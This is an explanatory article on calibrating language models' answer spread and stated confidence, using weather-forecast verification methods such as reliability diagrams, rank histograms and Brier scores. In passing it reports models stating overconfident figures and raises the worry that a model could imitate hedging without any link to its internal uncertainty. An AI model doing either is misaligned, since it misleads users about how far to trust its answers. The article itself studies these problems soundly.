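# Whether a Language Model's Internal Spread over Possible Answers Can Support Honest Confidence Reports

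## Answer spread, stated confidence and honesty

A large language model generates text by assigning probabilities to what might come next and picking among the options, so it can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Its *answer spread* is the set of probabilities it gives to those answers, with answers that mean the same thing grouped together. Users rarely see this spread, only a single reply. The reply sometimes includes a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" or a figure like "95%", which is the model's *stated confidence*.

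If the answer spread works as a forecast, answers that hold 70% of the weight are right about 70% of the time. Statisticians call this calibration, and weather forecasters call it reliability. Whether the model could describe its spread truthfully is a separate question. Calibration and truthful description both matter to anyone who relies on a reply, because language models tend to give wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and a reader who sees "95%" has little reason to check.

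### How a model produces an answer

Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. Software that always picked the most probable token would produce the same text every time. Most systems instead *sample*, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" would come next about one time in three.

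A setting called *temperature* changes those proportions. The software divides every score u by the temperature τ before it converts the scores:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In the same example, lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 95%. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely. The model's scores are the same at every temperature, so an answer spread can't be interpreted without knowing the temperature used. Outsiders cannot always choose that temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores the setting, and a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message that allows only a value of 1.

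Token probabilities differ from answer probabilities because many strings of tokens can express the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Nobody can list all those strings, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the sum. They sample many replies at temperature 1, have a second language model reduce each reply to a short standard answer, and count how often each answer appears. The *top-answer share* is the fraction of replies that give the most common answer.

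The number of different answers a model gives depends on which answers are treated as the same. Suppose a model, asked where Barack Obama was born, sometimes answers "Hawaii" and sometimes "Honolulu, Hawaii". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) point out in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* that a rule that groups answers only when each implies the other would separate these two and make the model look unsure. Counting only contradictions would show no disagreement between them.

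Training shapes the probabilities that make up a model's answer spread. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a *base model*. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as a quiz sheet would. Anthropic's documentation describes such models as not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore train them further, first on examples of instructions with suitable responses and then with rewards for replies that raters prefer or that pass some check. This produces a *post-trained model*, the kind people use in a chatbot. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites growing evidence that base models have well-calibrated signals of uncertainty and that post-training degrades them.

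Many post-trained models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the final reply. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this output as a series of steps followed by a response, and scores each step separately because confidence can shift between steps. Reasoning also makes the answer spread easier to misread. Once a run has written "so the answer must be Paris", the next-token probability of "Paris" is likely to be close to 100%, even if other runs would have reached Marseille. Measuring the spread requires rerunning the whole chain many times.

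### Hidden states and probes

Researchers can study a model from outside by sampling its answers repeatedly, or they can examine its internal computation. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes a long vector of numbers called the *hidden state*. The last layer produces the scores for the next token. The numbers in a hidden state have no labels, so researchers need a way to decode the information they carry.

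The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier or regression. The researcher runs the model on a large set of questions, records the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and labels each recording with the fact the probe should predict. The researcher then fits the probe to this data, which leaves the model unchanged, and tests it on held-out questions to see whether it generalizes. If it does, the information can be recovered from the hidden state, but the model may or may not use that information when it writes.

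A probe's labels determine what it measures. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, worked with five small Qwen2.5 models. For each question they sampled ten answers, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and labelled the question "consistent" if the disagreement fell below the median and "inconsistent" if it fell above. They trained probes to predict that label from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. These are *spread probes*, which predict how much the model's own answers vary and can be built without knowing the right answers. A *correctness probe* needs a set of the model's past answers marked right or wrong. The same hidden states can be used to train probes for different targets. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026)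 recorded them on 3,000 trivia questions and fitted one set of probes to correctness and another to the confidence the model went on to state.

### One question, three numbers

The resulting figures can differ widely, as in this invented example. Someone asks a model what year a bridge opened, in 50 separate runs at temperature 1. Thirty replies (60%) give 1932, twelve give 1933, and eight give various other years. When asked how confident it is in 1932, the model writes "95%". A correctness probe applied to the hidden state just after the model answers 1932 gives 45%.

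| Quantity | Value | How a researcher obtains it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-answer share | 60% | Sample 50 replies, group them by meaning, count | How often the model would give 1932 again |
| Correctness probe reading | 45% | Fit a probe on marked past answers, apply it to this hidden state | How often answers with comparable hidden states were right |
| Stated confidence | 95% | Ask the model and read its reply | What the model writes when someone asks for a figure |

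These numbers are compatible because each describes something different. The 60% share can be calculated without knowing when the bridge opened, and it would not change if historians established that the year was 1933. It is an estimate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points for 50 draws, which would rise to about 15 with the ten draws per question that Ghosh and colleagues used. The share also depends on the temperature. If a single token determined the year, halving the temperature would raise the share for 1932 from 60% to roughly 85%.

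The 45% depends partly on people outside the model, who graded the answers they used to fit the probe. A reading below the top-answer share could mean that the bridge question resembles others on which the model tends to repeat a common mistake. The reading also depends on where it is taken. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes had lower calibration error on hidden states recorded after the model had worked out its answer than on earlier ones.

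The model produces the 95% token by token, like the rest of the reply, and the form of a confidence report depends on the prompt. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Ghosh and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. A figure of 95% for an uncertain date is therefore ordinary, at least for small models like the ones they tested.

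In real measurements, stated confidence and probe readings diverge in a similar way. In the data of Ghosh and colleagues, the rank correlation between the two was 0.086, which is close to no relation, while the probe readings matched the agreement among sampled answers moderately well in most tests. They had fitted the probes to predict that agreement, so the second result is less impressive than it sounds. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) likewise found that correctness probes and stated confidence gave different probabilities for the same forecasts.

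### Faithful reports and accurate reports

The right choice among the three numbers depends on whether we want a faithful report or an accurate one. A *faithful report* matches the model's internal state, whether or not that state fits the world. An *accurate report* gives probabilities that match how often the model is right, whatever produced them.

Yona and colleagues introduced a score for faithfulness in 2024. For a reply that makes one claim, they measure the model's internal confidence as the share of resampled answers that do not contradict the claim. The reply's decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. Faithfulness is one minus the gap between internal confidence and decisiveness. In the bridge example, 20 of the 50 answers contradict 1932, so internal confidence is 0.60. If a reader takes "95%" at face value, decisiveness is 0.95 and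 the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If the model had written "60%", it would have scored 1. The score does not depend on the year the bridge actually opened.

Checking whether stated confidence is accurate takes many questions, because a single answer, such as that the bridge opened in 1932, is either right or wrong. Suppose researchers gather 1,000 questions on which the model's top answer has a 60% share, and the top answer is right on 450 of them. If the model states 60% confidence on every question, its reports are faithful to its spread but inaccurate. Reports of 45% would be accurate but not faithful, and reports of 95% would be neither. Reports of 60% would be both faithful and accurate only if 600 of the top answers were right.

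The 45% is more useful to a reader who wants to know when the bridge opened. The 2024 paper's objection to it rests on a thought experiment about a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy forums and may give the same false answer every time. Training the model to hedge that answer would bring its stated confidence closer to its accuracy, but the hedge would misrepresent the model's own confidence. This conflict also occurs in practice. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 10 datasets and found that methods designed to align confidence with accuracy can make reports less faithful.

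A weakness in the case for faithfulness is that the value of a faithful report depends on the calibration of the spread behind it. Under the reading that Yona and colleagues proposed in 2026, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Confident wrong answers then count as "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. But users seldom care whether a model would repeat itself, so repeatability is worth reporting to the extent that repeated answers tend to be correct.

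There is also some doubt about what a report should be faithful to. The hidden state is internal too, and "45%" would match the correctness probe. It is debatable whether the probe's figure is the model's own estimate or one that researchers constructed using their marked answers. A single percentage also conveys little of a spread. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, would have a model asked for the main city of France reply that it is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse or Marseille is possible. The equivalent reply for the bridge would name 1933 as the main alternative, at 24%.

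### From a spread to an honest report

The 60% in the bridge example can support an honest "60%" in the reply only if several conditions hold. The first is that, among questions where the top answer has a 60% share, that answer is right about 60% of the time. Otherwise, even an accurate description of the spread will mislead anyone who reads it as the chance of being right.

The spread must also exist inside a single run. The split of 30, 12 and 8 comes from fifty runs, but the model writes its reply in one. Each run might settle on a year because of its first few randomly sampled tokens, without any hidden state encoding the proportions. If the hidden state does encode them, a spread probe should be able to recover them, preferably before the answer begins.

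The model's stated confidence also has to reflect this internal information. If a probe recovers a confidence of 60% from the hidden state but the model writes "95%", the error arises between the hidden state and the reply.

A match between a model's spread and its stated confidence isn't enough to make the report honest. A model that wrote "60%" after every question would get the bridge question exactly right, but only by luck. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues worry about a subtler case, in which a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, and so imitate the style of faithful uncertainty with no link to its internal state. For a report to be honest, the spread has to be at least part of the reason the model writes what it does, and philosophers disagree about what else honesty requires of a speaker.

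## How forecasters test whether a spread is calibrated

Weather services also work with sets of predictions that disagree. A small error about today's conditions can grow into a large one about next week's, and a single run of a weather model doesn't show how large. Forecasters therefore run the model many times, with small changes (perturbations) to the starting conditions or the calculations, and use the disagreement among the runs as a measure of uncertainty. The set of runs is called an *ensemble*, and each run is a *member*. The main ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has 50 perturbed members. If 35 of them produce rain in Oxford on Saturday, the simplest forecast is a 70% chance of rain.

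Fifty replies sampled from a language model form an ensemble, like a set of weather forecasts, but they vary because of random token choices rather than perturbed starting conditions. Meteorologists have spent decades working out when an ensemble's spread can be read as a probability, and some of their tests apply directly to language models.

All the tests rest on the ideal that the real weather should be indistinguishable from one more member of the ensemble. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, express this as an assumption that, for each forecast, the members and the eventual observation are independent draws from the same distribution. Members can be far from the truth and still meet this ideal. For example, an ensemble can range from 5 to 25 degrees, provided that the real temperature varies just as widely on days with such forecasts.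 A single day can't show whether an ensemble meets the ideal, because almost any outcome is compatible with a wide range, so forecasters have to pool many cases and check the consequences of the ideal one at a time.

### Reliability diagrams

The most direct check is to group past forecasts by probability and plot how often the event happened in each group against the forecast probability. If it rained after 70% of the 70% forecasts, that point lies on the chart's diagonal. If it rained after only half of them, the point lies below the diagonal, which means the forecasts were too confident of rain.

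Suppose that a language model answers 1,000 questions. For 500 of them it gives its answer a 90% chance of being right, and 400 of those answers (80%) are right. For the other 500 it gives 50%, and 200 (40%) are right. The reliability diagram has two points, both ten percentage points below the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

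$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times |0.90 - 0.80| + 0.5 \times |0.50 - 0.40| = 0.10$$

The ECE depends on how the analyst groups the answers. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out, so wide groups can hide miscalibration.

A ten-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy can change what a reader should do. *GenCast* (2023), by Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, describes an AI weather model from Google DeepMind and uses the standard rule that someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L should do so whenever the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. If checking an answer costs $1 and acting on a wrong one costs $8, the reader should check any answer with more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong. Answers given 90% confidence appear safe to use unchecked, because their stated chance of error is 10%, but in the example they are wrong 20% of the time, so the reader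 should check them all.

Reliability diagrams have a trap for anyone who samples a model only a few times. Spaeth and Roberts, who work at ECMWF, simulated 200,000 forecasts that were perfectly reliable by construction and tested them with ensembles of different sizes. With 250 members, the points lay close to the diagonal. With 51 members the line was flatter, and with 11 it was much flatter, although nothing was wrong with the forecasts. The cause is luck in sampling. Some cases land in the high-probability group because their few members happened to agree, and in those cases the event is less likely than the members suggest. The same thing happens in reverse in the low-probability group. For a perfectly reliable system, the expected slope of the line is

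$$\text{slope} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance due to sampling}}{\text{total variance of the estimated probabilities}}$$

If a perfectly calibrated model's true probability of "yes" is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 across a set of yes-or-no questions, the expected slope with ten samples per question is 0.83. When all ten samples are "yes", the right answer is "yes" only 92% of the time. Spaeth and Roberts show that analysts can estimate the expected slope from the samples alone. To get the variance due to sampling, analysts average p(1 − p)/(m − 1) over all cases, where p is the share of samples that predict the event and m is the number of samples per case. They can then compare the observed slope with the estimated slope instead of with 1.

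The top-answer share is also biased upward, because the analyst picks the top answer after seeing the draws. A model split evenly between two answers will average a top-answer share of about 62% over ten draws and about 56% over fifty. If the top answer is right half the time, the model will wrongly look overconfident. The analyst can remove this bias by choosing the top answer from half of the draws and measuring its share in the other half, but the flattening that Spaeth and Roberts describe will remain.

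### Rank histograms

A reliability diagram is for events that either happen or don't. For a quantity such as temperature, forecasters can sort the ensemble members from lowest to highest and record where the true value falls among them, repeating this for many forecasts. With ten members, there are eleven possible positions, from below the lowest member to above the highest. If the true value behaves like another draw from the same distribution as the members, it's equally likely to take any of these positions. A chart of how often each position occurs, called a *rank histogram*, should therefore be flat, with about 9% of cases in each position. The true value will fall outside the range of even a perfect ten-member ensemble in two cases out of eleven, or 18%.

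If the histogram isn't flat, its shape helps to diagnose the fault. In a U-shaped histogram, the truth falls at or beyond the edges of the ensemble too often, so the spread is too narrow and the forecasts are overconfident. In a dome-shaped one, the truth falls near the middle too often, so the spread is too wide. A tilted histogram indicates bias. For example, if the truth falls below most of the members too often, the ensemble's forecasts are too high.

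Repeated values can produce a false diagnosis. In rainfall forecasts, many members may predict exactly zero, and the true value is often zero too. *RainAtlas* (2026), a rainfall dataset paper, notes that the usual method of counting the members below the truth puts all these dry cases in the lowest position. This creates an artificial L shape, which wrongly suggests that the forecasts predict too much rain. Language models repeat answers even more. In the bridge example, 30 of 50 replies gave 1932. If 1932 is the true year, the counting method places the truth below all 30, although it could equally go above or among them. Placing the truth at random among the tied replies removes the distortion.

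An ensemble can have a flat histogram without being useful. Suppose a forecaster ignores the current weather and fills the ensemble for every 5 June with temperatures drawn from that date in past years. If the climate is stable, the actual temperature is one more draw from the same distribution, so the histogram is flat. The forecasts are calibrated, but they give a reader no more information than an almanac would.

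### Comparing spread with error

Forecasters can also check whether the width of the ensemble matches the size of its errors. They usually average the members to get a single best forecast and measure its squared error. If members and truth come from the same distribution with variance σ², the truth varies around the centre with variance σ². The average of M members isn't exactly at the centre either, and its own variance is σ²/M. The expected squared error is the sum of the two:

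$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M} = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\sigma^2$$

*Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) gives the reason for this correction: the average of a finite ensemble is only an estimate of the average that infinitely many runs would give. The *spread-error ratio*, which meteorologists call the spread-skill ratio, compares what the ensemble implies with what happened:

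$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M} \times \frac{\text{average ensemble variance}}{\text{average squared error}}}$$

With 10 runs and an average variance of 4, the expected squared error is 4.4. If the observed squared error is 17.6, the ratio is √(4.4/17.6) = 0.5, so the spread is half as wide as it should be. A ratio above 1 would suggest that the spread is too wide.

That reading assumes the forecasts have little bias. If the ten runs had the right spread but a constant warm bias of about 3.6 degrees, the squared error would also be 17.6 and the ratio would still be 0.5. A rank histogram would distinguish the two faults, because a narrow spread produces a U shape and a warm bias produces a tilt.

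Published definitions of the ratio also differ slightly. *Xaurora* (Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the sampling error of the ensemble average from the squared error instead of multiplying the variance, which would give 0.48 in the example above. The two versions agree for a perfect ensemble.

Developers of AI weather models routinely report these tests. Price and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble. GenCast was at least as well calibrated, with ratios usually close to 1 and mostly flat rank histograms. GraphCast, an older model, produces only one forecast from a given starting point, so they built an ensemble from it by varying the starting conditions. That ensemble was consistently overconfident, with ratios below 1 and U-shaped histograms. GraphCast was trained to minimise the error of a single forecast and GenCast to generate samples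 of possible weather, so the way a model produces its spread can matter a good deal.

The ratio is an average over all cases, so an ensemble can get it right even if its spread is wide on days when its errors are small. Forecasters test for this by grouping cases by spread and computing the typical error in each group. In a good ensemble, groups with wider spreads have correspondingly larger errors.

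Xaurora failed part of this test. Walt and colleagues evaluated its ten-member ensembles from 56 starting dates in 2022 and found that the raw spread was generally too narrow, especially in the first days. They used forecasts from 2021 to fit a correction that widened or narrowed the members' differences from their average. The correction brought the spread-error ratio close to 1 and largely flattened the histograms. But when they sorted locations by spread, the relation between spread and error had the same slope as before, and the model was still overconfident where its members agreed most closely. The correction rescaled the spread but added no information about where the forecast was likely to fail. Raising a language model's temperature has much the same limitation, because it makes the replies more varied without adding information about which questions are hard.

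Having few samples also flattens the relation between spread and error. Spaeth and Roberts found that small ensembles make wide spreads look too wide and narrow spreads look too narrow, even in a perfect system. The effect is worst when the true spread barely changes from case to case, because most of the variation in the measured spread is then sampling noise.

### Scoring probabilities

None of these tests gives a single verdict on which of two forecasters is better. For that, forecasters use scores. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q. The score that the forecaster should expect is

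$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when q equals p. A forecaster therefore gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% expects a score of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.36 for reporting 95%.

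Plausible alternatives can lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%. The rule would reward exaggeration, which matters especially when developers use the score as a training reward.

The Brier score also separates calibration from the ability to tell cases apart. For forecasts in groups, where every forecast in group k has the same probability f_k, it splits into three parts:

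$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here n_k is the number of forecasts in group k, N is the total number of forecasts, o_k is how often the event happened in group k, and ō is how often it happened overall. The reliability term measures miscalibration, so a high value is bad. The resolution term measures how far the groups' outcomes differ from the overall average. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions.

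In the example of 1,000 questions, the model is right 60% of the time overall. In both groups, its forecasts differ from its accuracy by 0.10, so the reliability term is 0.10² = 0.01. The groups' accuracies of 80% and 40% each differ from the overall 60% by 0.20, so resolution is 0.20² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

| Forecasts | ECE | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
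|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50%, as in the example | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% and 40%, after correction | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

A model that gave 60% on every question and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but it would still score worse than the overconfident model. Readers couldn't use its confidence figures to decide which answers to check. A low ECE reported alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful. Miscalibration is often easier to fix than a lack of resolution. An analyst who knows the track record can relabel 90% as 80%, but relabelling can't distinguish stronger answers from weaker ones when every forecast is the same.

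AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.71 in the example and 0.5, or chance level, for the constant 60% forecast. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so if the model had given 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 50%, its AUROC would still be 0.71, although its ECE would have risen to about 0.39.

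For numerical forecasts, meteorologists use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which is related to the Brier score. It is the average distance between the ensemble members and the truth, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. Lower is better, and disagreement among members improves the score only if it is warranted. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, point out that such a score rewards calibration but does not enforce it.

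An ensemble's spread can match its errors well even when those errors are large. A 49-member ensemble built from Aardvark Weather, an AI model that forecasts directly from raw observations, had a spread-error ratio of 1.03 one day ahead, 0.95 at five days and 0.93 at ten. ECMWF's ensemble was less well calibrated by that measure on the first day, when its ratio was 1.24 and its spread was too wide. Yet the Aardvark ensemble's CRPS was 71% worse than ECMWF's on the first day and 9–17% worse on the tenth.

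The choice of score also matters for rare events. In *Probabilistic temperature forecasting* (2004), Stephen Jewson criticises the Brier score using the example of an event whose real probability is 4%. One forecaster gives it 10% and another 0%. The 0% forecast gets the better Brier score on average, because 0 is closer to 4 than 10 is. Jewson thinks 10% is clearly the better forecast, and prefers to score forecasts by their likelihood, the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a likelihood of zero, the worst possible.

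That severity is a problem when probabilities are estimated from sampled answers. If the right answer doesn't appear in ten replies, its estimated probability is zero, and one such question reduces the model's likelihood over the whole test to zero. Yet the model may well have given that answer a probability of 3%, and ten replies would miss such an answer about three times out of four. The Brier score limits the penalty for any one question, so it is more practical for small samples, despite Jewson's objection.

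### When a real link between spread and error does not help

If wide spreads go with large errors, using the spread should improve the forecast. Jewson, in *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* (2003), tested this on a year of ECMWF temperature forecasts for London's Heathrow airport, from a 51-member ensemble. He turned each ensemble into a bell-shaped probability forecast, centred on a corrected version of the ensemble average. He then compared four ways of setting its width, where s is the ensemble's spread on the day:

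| Width of the forecast | Source of the width | Result |
|---|---|---|
| γ | A constant, from past errors | The baseline |
| s | The day's spread, as it stands | Worse than long-run climate averages at the two shortest lead times |
| δs | The day's spread times a constant | Worse than the baseline overall |
| γ + δs | A constant plus part of the day's spread | Slightly better on the data used for fitting, no better on new data |

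In the last model, δ, which links spread to error, was significantly different from zero for every lead time and was around 0.6 for most of them. But when Jewson fitted the model to half of the year and tested it on the other half, the forecasts that used the spread were practically indistinguishable from those that ignored it.

The likely reason is that the predictable part of the uncertainty hardly changed from day to day. According to Jewson's 2004 summary, the variation in the calibrated width was only 5–20% of its average. Adjusting for such small changes brings little benefit, and estimating the adjustments from limited data adds errors. The δs model failed for a different reason. The raw spread was too small on average but varied too much, and multiplying it by one number to correct the average increased the variation further.

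These results come from one airport, one year and a forecasting system that is now more than two decades old, so they don't establish that ensemble spread is useless today. Jewson wrote that he would be happy to see them refuted. The same method, comparing forecasts made with and without the spread on new cases, can be used for language models. A model's answer spread could have a highly significant correlation with its errors across thousands of questions and still add little to a constant forecast equal to the model's average accuracy. The spread is more likely to help if the questions range from trivial to nearly impossible, because the uncertainty then varies much more than it did at Heathrow.

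### Applying the tests to language models

How many of these tests a language model's answers allow depends on whether the answers are numbers.

| Test | Numerical answers, such as a year | Text answers, such as a city |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | Share of replies later than 1930, against how often the true year is later | Share of replies that give an answer, against how often that answer is right |
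| Rank histogram | Position of the true year among the sampled years | Not possible, because cities have no order |
| Spread-error ratio | Variance of the sampled years, against the squared error of their average | Not possible, because cities have no average |
| Binning by spread | Typical error among questions with similar spreads | Error rate among questions with similar top-answer shares, which repeats the reliability diagram |

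The rank histogram is usually the safest starting point for numerical answers. A test set may mix years, populations and distances, and a spread-error ratio pooled across them would depend almost entirely on the questions with the largest numbers. Ranks don't depend on units or on the average of the replies, which can mislead when the replies form two clusters. If half the replies are 1832 and half are 1932, their average is 1882, which matches none of them.

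A simpler test for numbers is *coverage*, which checks whether, for example, 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Researchers have applied it to intervals that language models write out when asked. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), models looked up information and gave 90% intervals for numerical forecasts. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, covered the true value 79.1% of the time, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked for 99% intervals on rough estimation questions, and these covered the true value only 65% of the time on average. The intervals reached 99% coverage after they were adjusted using results from other questions.

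Both results concern stated confidence. To test the answer spread, a researcher would need to sample many numerical answers to each question and record where the true value falls among them.

Coverage alone is also easy to satisfy, since an interval from zero to a billion covers nearly everything. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) recommends reporting coverage together with interval length, a histogram similar to the rank histogram, and at least one overall score, because good results on one don't imply good results on the others.

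With text answers, the analyst can test only reliability by answer group. The analyst treats each answer's share of the replies as the probability that it is right, then checks over many questions how often answers with that share are right. The test can include every answer, not just the most common one. In the bridge example, 1933 had 24% of the replies, so answers with about that share should be right about 24% of the time. A cruder version needs only an average. If the truth behaves like one more reply, a reply should match the truth as often as it matches another reply. With the bridge's shares, two replies agree about 42% of the time, so over many questions with that pattern, a single reply should be right about 42% of the time. A model whose replies match each other much more often than they match the truth is overconfident.

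The text version of the test doesn't measure how far a wrong answer is from the right one. Toulouse and Tokyo are equally wrong answers to a question about the capital of France, whereas with numbers the analyst can see whether the model was one year out or a century out, and whether it tends to guess too early or too late. It is also hard to tell a spread that is too narrow from one in the wrong place, because both appear only as a top answer that is right less often than its share implies. The grouping rule also matters more, since it can change which answers count as right.

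For both kinds of answer, a calibration result depends on the questions tested as well as the model. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* offers a method for correcting a spread, but its theory guarantees calibration only on average, and only if new cases resemble the ones used for the correction. A model can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated on particular topics. If its 70% answers are right 90% of the time on geography and 50% of the time on sport, they will be right 70% of the time on a test with equal numbers of both. The model will then look calibrated, even though it is underconfident on geography and overconfident on sport.

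## Why a model's answer spread can be calibrated

Training a base model only adjusts its next-token probabilities. Researchers calculate the top-answer share afterwards from many replies. Developers don't train the model to match this share to its accuracy, so the two could easily have been unrelated.

Researchers had nevertheless found signs of calibration before 2025, mostly in multiple-choice tests. The answer in these tests is a single token, such as "B", so the answer spread is the model's next-token probabilities for the letters. Nakkiran and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that base models' probabilities for the letters were often calibrated, and that further training on human preferences often made them less calibrated.

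Calibration on open-ended questions is harder to explain because the training objective treats each wording of an answer as different text. In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a mechanism that could still produce calibration and tested it on dozens of models.

### How miscalibration raises the training loss

The theory represents the grouping of replies by meaning as a function B, which takes a question x and a reply z and returns a category. If p(z|x) is the probability that the model gives to the reply z, the share of answer k is

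$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The top-answer share, s, is the largest of these. A model is calibrated if its top answers with share s are right a fraction s of the time. The mathematics works for any grouping function, but a model can be calibrated under one grouping and miscalibrated under another.

Developers train base models to minimise *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, and it is the likelihood score that Jewson preferred, on a logarithmic scale. The probability of a reply is the probability of its answer times the probability of its wording given that answer, so its log loss is the sum of a part for the answer and a part for the wording. A model can reduce the first part without changing how it words anything.

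Suppose that a model has a 70% top-answer share on a large set of questions, but its top answer is right on only 60% of them. We could lower the top answer's share to 60% on all these questions by multiplying the probability of every string that expresses it by 6/7, and the probability of every other string by 4/3. When the top answer is right, the loss rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154. When it is wrong, the loss falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average change is

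$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023$$

The model lowers its log loss by about 0.023 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per question without learning any new facts. A share of 60% gives the lowest loss possible with this kind of change. If the share fell to 50%, nearly all of the improvement would disappear.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the same reasoning holds in general. They consider every adjustment that raises or lowers the top answer's weight by an amount that depends only on its share, without changing the proportions among its different wordings. They show that a model's top-answer share is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such adjustment would lower the model's average log loss.

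They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments could lower its loss only slightly. Small errors add very little loss, because the added loss grows roughly with the square of the error. A model with a 70% share and 67% accuracy adds only about 0.002 nats per question, a tenth of the added loss in the example above. Removing the last few points of miscalibration would therefore reduce the training loss very little.

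### Why the model must be able to predict its own answers

A language model has no single setting for the weight of an answer. It can make an answer less likely only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the change that each token needs:

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times \left[1 + (w-1)\,g\right]$$

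Here w is the factor by which the adjustment multiplies the top answer's share before rescaling, and g is the chance that the reply will end in the top answer if it continues with this token. A w of 0.643 reduces a share from 70% to 60%.

A hypothetical model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 70% of its replies and Sydney in the rest. Some replies begin with the city and others with "The", as in "The capital is Canberra".

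| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending in Canberra (g) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 35% | 100% | 30% |
| "Sydney" | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| "The" | 50% | 70% | 50% |

The probability of "The" stays the same because the word gives no clue about which city will follow. In those replies, the correction comes later, when the model reaches the city's name.

For this question the correction makes the reported confidence less accurate, since Canberra is right. It helps only on average, across all the questions whose top answer has a 70% share. Questions with a 95% share may need a different correction or none, so to apply this one the model must compute from the question alone that its top answer has a share of about 70%. That computation requires information about which answers the model is likely to give, but not about which answer is right.

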